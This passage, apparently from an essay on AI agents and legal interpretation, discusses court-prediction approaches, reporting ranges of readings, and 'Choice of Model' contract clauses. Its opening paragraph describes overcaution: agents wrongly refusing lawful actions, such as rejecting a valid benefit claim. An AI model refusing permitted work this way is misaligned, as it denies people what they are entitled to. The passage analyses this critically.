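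Refusing to act can also be harmful or unlawful. An autonomous weapon that wrongly declines to engage a lawful target may endanger allied soldiers, according to the workshop proceedings. An agent that rejects a valid benefit claim acts unlawfully. Caution works best where doing nothing is clearly legal and does little harm, as when an agent declines to copy a photograph whose licence is unclear.

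The workshop also considered agents that judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. This would work for most ordinary questions, where a court would apply a clear rule. It works least well in contested cases, where Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models did no better than chance at matching the real courts. In politically contested areas, the best prediction would also depend on the likely panel, so an agent might treat the same act as lawful before one set of judges and unlawful before another. Courts that review an official's decision with deference can uphold decisions they think are wrong, so a government agent that relied on predicting their rulings could make many such decisions.

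A system could report the range of readings instead of choosing one. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges use models to show the spread of possible outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using graders' disagreements to find the parts of a specification that need clearer definitions or more examples. Reporting the range is the most honest response when a person will make the decision, but it doesn't help an agent that has to act at once. Models with similar training can also share a mistake, so the range may look narrower than it is.

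Arbel and Hoffman also suggest a "Choice of Model" clause for contracts, which would regulate the use of AI predictions in a dispute. Parties who name a model in advance have at least agreed on which model's reading to use. A developer who chooses a reading of a statute for the people who must obey it has no such agreement from them, and so needs some other justification.
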